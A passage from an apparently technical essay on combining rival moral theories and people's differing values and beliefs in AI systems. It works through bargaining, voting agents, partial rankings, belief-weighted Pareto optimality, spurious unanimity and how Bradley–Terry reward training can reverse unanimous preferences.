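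His own objection is harder to answer, because it compares plans by each theory's scores. Suppose two theories start at 50 per cent each, and news is about to raise one of them to 60 per cent. If the news favours theory 1, the agent will choose between a risky option that scores (5, 1) and a safe one that scores (4, 4). If it favours theory 2, the risky option will score (1, 5) and the safe one will still score (4, 4).

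An agent that follows its favourite theory takes the risky option whichever theory the news supports. If theory 1 is correct, the news supports it with probability 0.6, so the plan's expected score under theory 1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The expected score under theory 2 is also 3.4. Always taking the safe option scores 4 under both theories, so the agent's plan is dominated.

A fixed exchange rate between the theories' points prevents this. The agent would take the risk after news favouring theory 1 only if one of theory 1's points counted for more than two of theory 2's, and after the opposite news only if one of theory 2's points counted for more than two of theory 1's, and these conditions can't both hold. Narrow variance normalisation doesn't prevent it, because with two options it again chooses the one preferred by the theory with the higher credence. Gustafsson extends the objection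 to variance normalisation and several other methods that avoid comparing theories' scales.

The news in this example, oddly, also determines which options are available, but Gustafsson says a more complicated case works without that assumption. An agent could also avoid the loss by choosing its whole plan in advance and keeping to it. Developers can train an AI system to do that, but they then need a way to compare whole plans, and before the news there is a tie for favourite theory.

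### Parliaments and bargaining

Nick Bostrom and others proposed thinking of moral theories as parties in a parliament, each with delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and vote. The proposal is attractive because a party with few delegates can still win the issues that matter most to it, but the outcome depends on rules that the proposal leaves open. For example, under simple majority voting, H1 would decide every issue if it held 51 per cent of the seats.

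Drawing lots gives minorities a chance but can be inefficient. If each hypothesis dictates the choice with a probability equal to its credence, the assistant funds the clinic half the time and the sanctuary the other half. The expected scores are (50, 5), but y scores (60, 7) and so dominates the lottery. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that if a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent favours a disastrous action, and the system draws lots at every step, disaster is nearly certain in the long run. The chance is 63 per cent after 1,000 draws.

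Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out a version with bargaining and no voting. It uses the Nash product with credences as exponents and maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂,

where d is again the disagreement point. Like the ordinary Nash product, this rule needs no common scale. Splitting a hypothesis into two identical copies makes no difference, because the exponents of the copies add up to the original credence.

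The disagreement point d is hard to identify, because hypotheses inside a system don't negotiate. It could be each hypothesis's lowest score among the available options. In the charity example that gives d = (0, 0), and bargaining picks y. Adding w lowers d to (−900, 0). With equal exponents, the option with the largest plain product is chosen. The products are 960 × 7 = 6,720 for y and 900 × 10 = 9,000 for z, so bargaining now picks z. As with variance normalisation, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this switch by setting d from the efficient options only.

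*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version that divides the person's resources among the hypotheses in proportion to their credences. This suggests a more natural disagreement point, at which each hypothesis's share goes to the cause it ranks highest. If H1's half of the budget went to the clinic and H2's half to the sanctuary, and the benefits were proportional to spending, the scores would be (50, 5). Putting the whole budget into y would be better under both hypotheses, and adding w would change nothing.

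Bargaining can also limit what some philosophers call fanaticism, where a very unlikely hypothesis determines decisions because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. Because there are about 10¹⁹ insects, maximizing expected value may still require her to devote her life to helping them. This isn't obviously mistaken, since most people accept that a small chance of doing serious wrong can be a reason for caution.

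Bargaining does not always prevent it either. Suppose the system has 99 per cent credence in H1 and 1 per cent in H2, and chooses between options with scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the disagreement point is (−100, 0), bargaining picks the second option for certain. Under H1, disagreement is so much worse than either option that H1's delegates would accept almost any deal.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are also uneasy about how the rule compromises. Someone torn between two charities may want to give half the money to each. Bargaining can recommend that split where expected value would put everything into one charity, but it rates tossing a coin and giving everything to the winner as equally good, because the expected scores are the same. Few people who want to split a donation would agree. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to the best version of expected value, but in the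 version published in 2024 they call it an open question.

### Why deciding issue by issue is inefficient

A stronger reason for their original doubt is that the result of bargaining depends on whether a system considers decisions separately or together. Suppose H1 and H2 have equal credence and favor different options in two decisions. In the first, the difference in value between those options is 10 points under H1 and 1 point under H2. In the second, it is 1 point under H1 and 10 points under H2.

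If the system tosses a fair coin for each decision, the expected score under H1 is ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5, and it is the same under H2. If it follows H1 on the first decision and H2 on the second, the score is 10 under each hypothesis. So although a coin toss is a fair way to settle either decision alone, tossing a coin for both is Pareto-dominated by following H1 on the first and H2 on the second.

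Bargaining over each decision separately leads to those coin tosses. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with only two options and a disagreement point that gives each theory its lower score, maximizing the Nash product gives a lottery in which each theory's preferred option has a probability equal to the credence in that theory. The size of the stakes has no effect because the decision contains nothing to compare them with.

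In their own example, a woman must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. One theory cares much more about the donation and the other much more about the killing. Letting two die and giving to extinction prevention scores (9, 9), whereas a coin toss on each choice has expected scores of (0, 0). Bargaining over all four combinations together leads to the better result.

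No system can bargain over all its future decisions at once. A system that maximizes expected value with fixed scales doesn't need to, provided the decisions don't affect each other's value. If one H1 point equals one H2 point, the first decision goes to H1 by 10 to 1 and the second to H2 by 10 to 1, even if the system considers them years apart. If the system instead rescales every decision to a range of 0 to 1, both decisions become ties and the inefficiency returns. In this example, keeping the scales fixed matters more than choosing them precisely, because any exchange rate between 0.1 and 10 produces the same trade.

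### Experiments with reinforcement learning

In 2020, Ecoffet and Lehman tried two voting methods on small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In the basic version, a runaway trolley heads towards X people, where X is between 1 and 10, and the agent can divert it towards one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. The deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm the agent causes, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0.

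Their first method, Nash voting, gives each theory its own learning agent and the same budget of votes for an episode. The agents spend votes for or against actions. The system multiplies each agent's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium between the agents. The method is related to the Nash product only by name.

In the basic trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, whether diverting the trolley would save a fraction of a person or nine people. Neither agent had any reason to save votes, because there was only one decision to make. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the agents didn't know in advance how many people could be saved in the second, they used fewer votes when the stakes were low and saved votes for later.

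A version with three options showed a second failure.

| | Push a man onto the track | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose to divert, even though diverting is an obvious compromise when X is large. The agent for the more credible theory could put its whole budget behind its favourite option and win outright. Compromises did appear when the agents trained without knowing which theory they would face. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting can violate the Pareto condition, because Nash equilibria can be inefficient, but they don't prove it. Training was also often unstable.

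The second method, variance voting, doesn't let the agents vote tactically. It predicts each action's future score under each theory, divides the predictions by their typical spread over the situations the agent meets, and adds the results, weighted by credence. It chose the compromise when the credences were similar. It also responded to the stakes even when there was only one decision, because the spread is an average over many values of X. This makes the method closer to broad variance normalisation than to narrow.

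In a simplified version of the calculation, the basic problem is a single choice, and X is equally likely to be any value from 1 to 10. The two actions differ by X − 1 under utilitarianism and by 1 under deontology. The typical spread for utilitarianism is then about 5.2 times the spread for deontology, so at equal credence the agent diverts the trolley when X is above 6.2.

Adding a "doomsday" action, with scores of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, spoiled this result. Neither theory favoured doomsday, but in many cases adding it made the agent do nothing instead of diverting the trolley. In the simplified calculation, the ratio of the spreads rises from 5.2 to about 31, and at equal credence X would have to exceed 32 before the agent diverted the trolley. Adding doomsday did not affect Nash voting. The agent could delete a clearly dominated action like this one beforehand,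 but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to extend that remedy to harder cases.

Variance voting provably never takes an action if another is at least as good under every theory and better under one. The proof covers one action at a time, judged by what will follow if the agent keeps to its current policy, and it assumes that training has settled. In at least one environment, the spreads of the theories' values never settle.

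These experiments were demonstrations more than measurements, since each variant had a single training run and the researchers wrote the scores by hand. Later philosophical work has mostly made the objections more precise, as with Gustafsson's dominated plans. Work on language models has replaced hand-written scores with learned ones, as in Williams's 2024 tests with about a dozen principles. Learned scores make realistic tasks possible, but they don't settle the exchange rate between value models, and comparison data alone may not identify it.

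### Leaving some comparisons unresolved

All these methods rank every option. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't do that. He starts from theorems in population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. In these theorems, several conditions that each seem compelling together form a cycle in which each outcome must be at least as good as the next. A complete ranking has to violate one of these conditions, and Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one violation into a powerful system while people disagree about which condition to give up.

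He thinks learning the ranking from human judgments doesn't help, because the output is still a complete ranking and people's own judgments contain the same conflict. He thinks a fixed exchange rate between theories doesn't help either, because it makes no conceptual sense for totals and averages.

He instead proposes letting the system treat some comparisons between options as unresolved. He proves that a cycle requires at least two unresolved comparisons, because if only one were unresolved, the others would determine it by transitivity.

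He proves a similar result for a system that assigns probabilities to rankings. In a cycle of n conditions, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. Each ranking violates at least one condition, so the n probabilities of violation add up to at least 1 and can't all be below 1/n. With four conditions, at least one therefore has a 25 per cent or greater chance of being violated.

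For rival hypotheses, the simplest partial ranking puts a above b only when a dominates b. In the charity example, it puts x, y and z above w and leaves the other comparisons open. This ranking satisfies the strong Pareto condition by construction and needs no common scale, and adding w doesn't change how it orders x, y and z.

But the assistant still has to do something with the money. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, treating the unresolved options as equally good, and searching or researching further. He admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing is also an option, and it may be dominated if the money stays in the bank while people and animals suffer. Choosing at random among x, y and z has expected scores of about (53, 5.7), which y dominates, even though each of the three is efficient.

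Treating unresolved options as equally good can also leave the assistant with a dominated option after a series of choices. Suppose it has chosen x and can switch to z, then from z to a clinic slightly worse than x, with scores of (99, 0). Both comparisons are unresolved, so it may make both switches and end up with an option that x dominates. To avoid this, it has to remember the options it has given up or plan the whole sequence in advance.

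Eckersley also proposes that the system take the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and ask for supervision otherwise. In the charity example, x and z each have a 50 per cent chance of being best, so the assistant would ask. But y isn't best under either hypothesis, so this rule would never pick it, however good a compromise it is.

Asking a person is the most useful of these responses when there is time, because the answer can supply the missing exchange rate. The values still conflict, and a user who picks y is making the trade-off between people and animals that the assistant couldn't make. A system that must act before anyone answers needs its own default trade-off.

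## Value models that rest on different beliefs about the facts

The earlier guarantees for weighted sums assume that everyone assigns events the same probabilities. But people who share an assistant often differ in what they expect to happen, as well as in what they want. A system with fixed weights may then follow a policy even when there is another they would all prefer.

### Why fixed weights miss the bet

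In Critch and Russell's cake example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that a cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. Each scores a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Both prefer a bet that gives the whole cake to whoever is right about its colour over an even split, because each expects the bet to be worth 27 (90 per cent of 30). Neither cares about the colour itself, which matters only because they disagree about it, as in a bet on trivia.

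Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum, with weight r on Alice and 1 − r on Bob. Giving Alice the cake totals 30r, splitting it totals 20, and giving it to Bob totals 30(1 − r). The colour doesn't affect these totals, so the robot always splits the cake if r is between ⅓ and ⅔, gives it all to Alice if r is higher, and gives it all to Bob if r is lower. At exactly ⅔, splitting ties with giving Alice everything. The robot could let the colour break the tie, but Bob would never get more than half, so he could expect at most 20. Alice is in the same position at ⅓. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet does.

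This is consistent with the Polytope Lemma, because the bet maximises an equally weighted sum of the utilities Alice and Bob expect before the robot looks. The robot's mistake is keeping the weights equal after it looks.

### How the weights shift

Let P₁(o) be the probability that the first party's beliefs gave to everything the system has observed so far, given its own past actions. Let E₁(a) be that party's expected score, by their own updated beliefs, if the system now takes action a and then continues with its policy. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, each of its actions maximises

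w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(a) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(a).

The earlier caveat about zero weights applies here too. If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of ½, seeing a red cake changes Alice's weight to ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to ½ × 0.1 = 0.05.

| Action after seeing red | Alice's part | Bob's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 13.5 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Split | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

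The robot gives Alice the cake, and after seeing green it gives Bob the cake for the same reason. If each were only 60 per cent sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and the robot would split the cake under the formula. The bet is better only when each is more than two thirds sure.

The proof uses an imaginary coin. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her scores count. If it lands tails, the world works as Bob believes and only his scores count. An efficient policy for the two people is then the best policy for a single agent who doesn't know how the coin landed. When the agent sees red, the odds of heads rise from 1:1 to 9:1 by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, no observation could change these odds, and the policy would maximize Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

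In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of this work, Critch (2017) points out that the coin links the question of whose values to pursue to a question of fact. The link is odd when the value models stand for people, since being good at predicting colours doesn't make Alice's interests matter more. The link makes more sense when the models are rival hypotheses about values that also make factual predictions, because shifting credence towards the hypothesis that predicts better is ordinary learning.

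Small differences in forecasts can eventually give one person almost all the weight. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Alice gives rain a 60 per cent chance every day, Bob gives it 50 per cent, and neither changes their mind. If it rains on 219 days out of 365 (60 per cent), Alice's weight grows to about 1,550 times Bob's. Bob accepted this risk at the start, but after a year his values have almost no influence on what the assistant does.

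### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both want the bet, but an outsider with any single view about the colour would expect it to lower their combined total. If the probability of red is q, the bet gives Alice an expected 30q and Bob an expected 30(1 − q), for a total of 30, while splitting gives a total of 40. There is also no shared belief under which the bet is better for both people, because Alice gains only if q is above ⅔ and Bob gains only if q is below ⅓.

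In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin uses "spurious unanimity" to describe people agreeing on what to do for conflicting reasons. In his example, a poor country with old traditions can have a free bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. One group wants the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, which they would welcome. The other group treasures the old way of life and wants the bridge because they expect little to change. Mongin argues that the organisation paying for the bridge shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to build it.

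He argues that an outside observer needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that a bare preference isn't a reason. The Pareto principle lets the observer use only people's preferences and their reasons for them. When those reasons conflict, the observer has no basis for a ranking. The argument shows only that the unanimous preference doesn't settle whether the bridge is a good idea.

One can reply that adults who know they disagree are entitled to bet. Critch and Russell also argue for honouring such agreements on practical grounds, because parties who expect more from a shared system are more likely to share one. Two nations that can't agree on a policy may instead race to build separate systems. These are good reasons to permit a bet that people ask for, but weaker reasons for a system to arrange one for people who never noticed that they disagreed.

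Mongin shows that spurious unanimity arises whenever two people's probabilities differ, however slightly, and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, provided that events can be divided finely enough. For example, suppose Alice gives a red cake a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.55. Both also expect a spinner to stop on "win" 87 per cent of the time, whatever the cake's colour. Alice then gives a red cake together with a win a probability of about 0.52, and Bob gives it about 0.48. So both prefer that Alice gets the cake if it is red and the spinner stops on "win", and Bob gets it otherwise, rather than the reverse.

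### Combining beliefs and values separately

A natural design combines everyone's probabilities into one set and everyone's scores into another, then maximises expected value. With equal weights, the robot would give red a probability of ½. It would calculate that the bet is worth 15 to each person and the split 20, so it would split the cake even though both people prefer the bet.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) prove that only dictatorial rules for combining beliefs meet four conditions: the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, its values depend only on their values, the rule for beliefs respects unanimity, and the result is always Pareto optimal. Better averaging therefore can't guarantee Pareto optimality while the other three conditions hold.

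Mongin reports his related 1995 theorem, which assumes that the observer maximises expected value, as the individuals do. Under technical conditions, the observer can then satisfy the weak form of the Pareto principle only by copying one person's probabilities or one person's scores. No rule can satisfy the strong form.

Choices that affect only one person show why. Suppose the robot can give Alice either a ticket worth one point if the cake is red or c points for certain. Bob doesn't care which she gets. Alice prefers the ticket if c is below 0.9 and the points if c is above 0.9. Since Bob is indifferent, the strong form requires the robot to rank the two options as Alice does. It can do this for every c only if it gives red a probability of 0.9. By the same argument, a ticket for Bob requires a probability of 0.1. A robot with a single probability for red therefore can't match both people's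 preferences, even though each choice affects only one of them.

### Unanimity limited to shared beliefs

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) avoids the impossibility by narrowing the Pareto condition. Its example is a duel that either of two gentlemen can call off. Each scores winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so fighting is worthwhile only if his chance of winning is above five sixths. Both want to fight because each thinks his chance is at least 85 per cent. At least one must be wrong, so their shared wish gives society no reason to favour the duel.

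Their restricted condition applies only to lotteries, which they define as options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's scores are a linear combination of people's scores and its probabilities are a linear combination of people's probabilities. The result about probabilities is surprising, since the condition doesn't cover options that depend on events whose probabilities people dispute.

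The proof starts from events that everyone considers 50 per cent likely. If E is such an event, everyone is as happy to get x if E happens and y otherwise as to get y if E happens and x otherwise. Society must therefore be indifferent between the two as well, so it also gives E a probability of ½. The rest of the proof extends this to all other events, assuming that events can be divided as finely as needed.

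The theorem allows negative weights on beliefs, as long as the weights sum to one. With weights of 1.125 on Alice's beliefs and −0.125 on Bob's, the robot would be certain that the cake is red, even though neither Alice nor Bob is certain. Gilboa and colleagues note that further conditions from Mongin's work rule out such weights.

Even with positive weights, averaging probabilities can give different results depending on whether the robot averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a neighbour reports that the cake is red, and everyone thinks such a report is four times as likely for a red cake as for a green one. If the robot averages Alice's 0.9 and Bob's 0.1 and then applies Bayes' rule, it goes from 0.5 to 0.8. If Alice and Bob update first, to about 0.97 and 0.31, their average is 0.64. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) proves that, given minimal Pareto and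 continuity conditions, a group that maximises expected value and updates by Bayes' rule must combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically. Geometric pooling multiplies people's probabilities, each raised to a weight, and rescales the results to add up to one. With equal weights, it gives 0.8 in this example whether the pooling happens before or after the update.

But geometric pooling can change a probability that everyone agrees on. Suppose Alice gives three possible colours probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and Bob gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The pooled probability of the first colour is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A system that pools this way therefore violates the restricted condition of Gilboa and colleagues, so the developer has to choose which property to keep.

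Adopting a probability that everyone shares can also be a mistake. Mongin describes an urn of black balls with a few white ones, say 5 per cent. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and tell nobody its colour. An observer then asks both of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew white thinks the chance is 5 per cent, because the other person must also have drawn white. Someone who drew black thinks it is 95 per cent. If both answer 5 per cent, the observer can infer that both drew white and the total is certainly even, but linear and geometric pooling both give 5 per cent.

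Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian Social Aggregation with Almost-Objective Uncertainty*, object on similar grounds that the restricted condition can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information. They add that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition already knows enough to pool that information.

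Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, use a different test, under which one option dominates another only if everyone prefers it and some single belief would justify everyone's preference. They reason that tastes can't be wrong, but when a trade is based on incompatible beliefs, somebody may be mistaken. The cake bet fails this test because no single q is both above ⅔ and below ⅓. Trades based on taste can still pass, such as giving the icing to Alice and the sponge to Bob if those are the parts they prefer.

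### Vague beliefs

Differing beliefs can still conflict when people are unsure of exact probabilities, as they often are. In the model of Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), each person has a set of plausible probabilities and judges one option at least as good as another only if this holds under every probability in the set. Otherwise the person may withhold judgment. If the system ranks options in the same way, respects every unanimous judgment and gives everyone positive weight, its set can include only probabilities that everyone finds plausible. If Alice considers anything from 0.5 to 0.9 plausible for red, and Bob anything from 0.1 to 0.5, the system must use exactly 0.5. If Bob's range stops at 0.4, no probability is plausible to both, so the system must give one of them no weight.

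Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets plausibility vary by degree. Each person i has a score function uᵢ and a penalty function cᵢ, where cᵢ(p) = 0 marks the most plausible beliefs and larger numbers mark less plausible ones. A person judges f at least as good as g if, for every possible belief p,

(expected score of f under p) + cᵢ(p) ≥ (expected score of g under p).

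The axiom in the main theorem, Standard Pareto, requires the system to judge f at least as good as g whenever everyone does. Nakamura also assumes that, for each person, there are two outcomes between which only that person has a preference. It follows that the system's scores are a weighted sum of people's scores, with weights αᵢ, plus a constant. It also follows that the system's penalty for each belief p is at least αᵢcᵢ(p) for every person i, where cᵢ(p) is that person's own penalty for p.

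Suppose Alice thinks the most plausible chance of red is 60 per cent and Bob thinks it is 59 per cent. Each has a penalty of zero at their own estimate and a gradually higher penalty at less plausible probabilities. If both have positive weights, the system's penalty is above zero at every probability, because at least one of theirs is. But the model requires every agent, including the system, to have a penalty of zero at some probability. So one of them gets no weight, although their estimates differ by only one percentage point.

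Nakamura then derives the same formula from two weaker axioms. Constant Pareto applies unanimity only to options whose results are certain. Liberalism requires the system to follow a person's preference between options that matter only to that person, such as the colour of their shirt. This result is in one way more troubling than Sen's theorem about protected choices, which assumes that people have preferences about each other's affairs. Here, different views about what is most plausible are enough to cause the conflict.

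The formula is necessary for Standard Pareto but doesn't guarantee it. In Nakamura's example, two people have identical preferences. Options f and g both score 0 in one state, and in the other f scores 2 and g scores 4. If p is the probability of the second state and each person's penalty is 2p, then f gets 2p + 2p = 4p, so both people judge it at least as good as g. A system that averages their scores and uses half the penalty fits the formula, but it gives f only 2p + p = 3p and ranks it below g.

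The example also raises a doubt about the model. Because f is never better than g and is sometimes worse, a system doesn't seem to wrong people by overruling their judgment that f is at least as good as g. The impossibility is therefore less worrying where it depends on judgments this lenient.

In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) use sets of plausible probabilities to study what a system should do when people withhold judgment. Under their axiom, Pareto*, if nobody judges option f to be at least as good as option g, the system must not do so either. In their example, two politicians, Ann and her rival, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In state A, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to her rival. In state B, these values are reversed. Both politicians consider any probability of A from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible.

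Ann's expected score from the reform ranges from −50 to 10, and so does her rival's. Neither can judge the status quo at least as good as the reform, because each has some plausible belief under which the reform is better. Pareto* then forbids the system to judge the status quo at least as good. But their expected scores add up to −40 at every probability, so a system that weights them equally prefers the status quo whatever probability it uses. Ann doubts that the status quo is at least as good because of probabilities near 0.8, while her rival doubts it because of probabilities near 0.2, so their agreement is spurious even though their beliefs are identical.

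Their first theorem assumes that each person has some pair of outcomes that only they care about. Pareto* then requires the system's scores to be a weighted sum. Either one person has all the weight, or everyone with positive weight assigns the same exact probability to each event, rather than merely sharing a vague set of beliefs.

They therefore limit the axiom to options on which people's tastes agree. Suppose the reform is worth 30 to both politicians in state A and −70 to both in state B, so it is worthwhile only if A's probability is at least 0.7. Ann considers probabilities of 0.6 to 0.8 plausible, and her rival considers 0.2 to 0.3 plausible. Neither judges the reform at least as good as the status quo, so the system must not either. Danan and colleagues' restricted condition, which also requires agreement in tastes, would let the system assign A a probability of 0.8 and endorse the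 reform. Kurata and Nakamura's second theorem rules this out. Whichever plausible probability distribution is picked from each person, the system's set must contain some weighted average of those picked. If 0.6 and 0.3 are picked, the system must consider at least one probability from 0.3 to 0.6, and the reform is not worthwhile at any probability in that range.

An assistant that needs a definite answer to every question can't always satisfy this condition. If both people consider every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible, one could pick 0.2 for both or 0.8 for both, so the system's set must contain both numbers, and a single exact probability can't meet the condition. The assistant could keep the whole set and use a further rule to choose, such as picking the option with the best worst-case expected score, but its final choices would then satisfy the condition only in a weaker sense.

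### Whose probabilities the system should use

A developer can have the system score outcomes with each person's value model and use its own probabilities for everything else. If every person's scores get a positive weight, no available policy is better for everyone according to the system's probabilities. Alice and Bob each give up 7 points they expected from the bet. They also depend on the system's forecasts, so if the system is badly informed, everyone suffers from the same mistake.

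Letting each person's beliefs count recovers those 7 points but requires the system to know what people believe. Critch lists private information, the need to learn people's beliefs, and incentives to misreport them among the unsolved problems. In the cake example, if Alice reports her beliefs honestly, Bob gains by saying that he gives red a 50 per cent chance instead of 10. After a red cake, the weights are then 0.45 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob, so splitting the cake gives a weighted total of 14, compared with 13.5 for giving it all to Alice. After a green cake, Bob still gets the whole cake. By his real beliefs, Bob now expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29. Alice expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is less than she would get from always splitting.

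The person who loses the bet also has a reason to back out of the arrangement. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob would rather have half of it than nothing. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts work only if people remain willing to uphold them after the system has settled their bets.

Kurata and Nakamura discuss a condition that suggests a compromise. Exchange Pareto, which extends an earlier idea of Billot and Qu, counts an agreement only if each person finds the option at least as good under everybody's probabilities, not only their own. The agreement on the cake bet doesn't count, because Alice would expect only 3 from the bet under Bob's beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if everyone strictly agrees about at least one pair of outcomes, a system satisfies this condition exactly when its scores are a weighted sum of people's scores and its beliefs are a weighted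 average of theirs. So a robot with such scores can give red any probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and respect every agreement that counts under exchange Pareto.

But the system must then stay within the range of people's beliefs even when it has better evidence. In Mongin's urn example, the right answer is far outside that range. A better default for most shared assistants is to collect evidence from everyone, tell each person what the others know, and use the resulting probabilities to score outcomes. If Alice and Bob still disagree and want to bet, the assistant can offer them a bet with stakes they choose, instead of making its general concern for each of them depend on who forecasts better.

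### Beliefs hidden in learned value models

A system that learns from comparisons may not be able to make this choice, because its value models can already contain people's factual beliefs. Suppose two annotators compare a response that recommends a new remedy with one that recommends a standard treatment. Both score recovery at 10 and no recovery at 0, and both think the standard treatment works half the time. The first thinks the remedy works 80 per cent of the time, and the second thinks 20 per cent. If each judges by expected score, the first gives the remedy 8, the second gives it 2, and both give the standard treatment 5. Models fitted to their choices would show opposite values, although both people want patients to recover.

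If a trial later finds that the remedy works 20 per cent of the time, the first annotator should switch to the standard treatment. But the fitted model would keep recommending the remedy, because it stores the old belief as part of the reward. Using the system's own probabilities for other events doesn't remove that belief, and can count a factual belief twice, once in the reward and once in the forecast.

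People can also make the same choice despite having opposite beliefs and opposite values, as Mongin's construction shows. Suppose one annotator thinks an event has a 90 per cent chance, and scores a response 1 point above its rival if the event happens and 1 point below it otherwise. The expected difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A second annotator gives the event a 10 per cent chance and has the opposite scores, so the expected difference is again 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, both prefer the response about 69 per cent of the time. Repeating the comparison between these two responses can't reveal that the annotators want opposite things, however many times it is done.

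Developers can separate annotators' values from their beliefs by asking them to compare outcomes described as certain, such as "the patient recovers after a week of side effects", and asking about probabilities in other questions. They can also state the relevant probabilities in the prompt and vary them to see whether the preferences change. Both methods work best when the facts are easy to list. An annotator judging a long answer about tax policy relies on many beliefs about its effects, and may not be able to say which of them decided the choice.

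## How reward training can reverse a unanimous preference

Even when annotators' comparisons reflect only their values, the reward model with the smallest total loss may score response b above response a when every annotator prefers a. Whether this can happen depends on how freely the model can set each response's reward and on which pairs the annotators compared.

### When every response has its own reward

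Suppose the list of responses is fixed, training can give each response any reward, and annotators compare every pair equally often. Let w(a, b) be the share of annotators who prefer a to b, and let B(a) be the sum of w(a, b) over all other responses b. B(a) is a form of the Borda score, and it ranks responses the same way as the points for position described earlier.

At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, a tiny change in r(a) leaves the total loss unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero gives

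B(a) = sum over all other responses b of σ(r(a) − r(b)).

Adding σ(0) = ½, the term for comparing a with itself, to both sides gives B(a) + ½ = G(r(a)), where G(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over every response b, including a. G is the same function for every response and increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score gets a higher reward. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, credit this equivalence to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

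If everyone prefers a to b, the Borda score B(a) is at least one point higher than B(b). Anyone who prefers b to a third response c also prefers a to c, so w(a, c) is at least w(b, c). The comparison between a and b also adds one point to B(a) and none to B(b).

For example, suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The Borda scores are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, and the fitted rewards are about 1.24, 1.55 and 0. Training ranks B above C, as all five annotators do. It also ranks B above A, although three of the five prefer A, so a method can respect unanimous preferences without always following the majority.

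For some data, no finite rewards minimize the loss. If everyone likes A most, for example, raising A's reward always lowers the loss. A small penalty on large rewards solves this without changing the order. A penalty of (λ/2)r(a)² for each response adds λr(a) to the right-hand side of the equation, so that side still increases with r(a).

The assumption about equal comparisons matters more. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators rank four responses c, a, b, d, another 10 per cent rank them a, b, d, c, and the last 10 per cent rank them d, c, a, b. Everyone prefers a to b. But if the developer collects only comparisons of a with c, c with d, and b with d, then a beats c 10 per cent of the time, c beats d 80 per cent, and b beats d 90 per cent. Rewards of −0.81 for a, 2.20 for b, 1.39 for c and 0 for d fit these figures exactly. Response b scores three points higher than a because a was compared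 only with c, which most annotators rank first, while b was compared only with d, which most rank last.

### One set of weights for every response

A reward model must also score responses that were not in its training data, so it computes the reward from features. These are numbers that describe the prompt and response, and a language model usually produces them. The simplest reward model is linear. With two features x₁ and x₂, the reward is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and training chooses the weights θ₁ and θ₂.

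Ge and colleagues study this linear case and assume that each annotator's ranking also comes from a weighted sum of the features. For each comparison, training applies a loss function ℓ to the reward of the rejected response minus the reward of the preferred one. Their theorem covers any ℓ that goes below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing. For every such loss, there is a set of responses and annotators for which training reverses a unanimous preference, even if every annotator ranks every response. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions, as do the exponential and hinge losses often used in machine learning.

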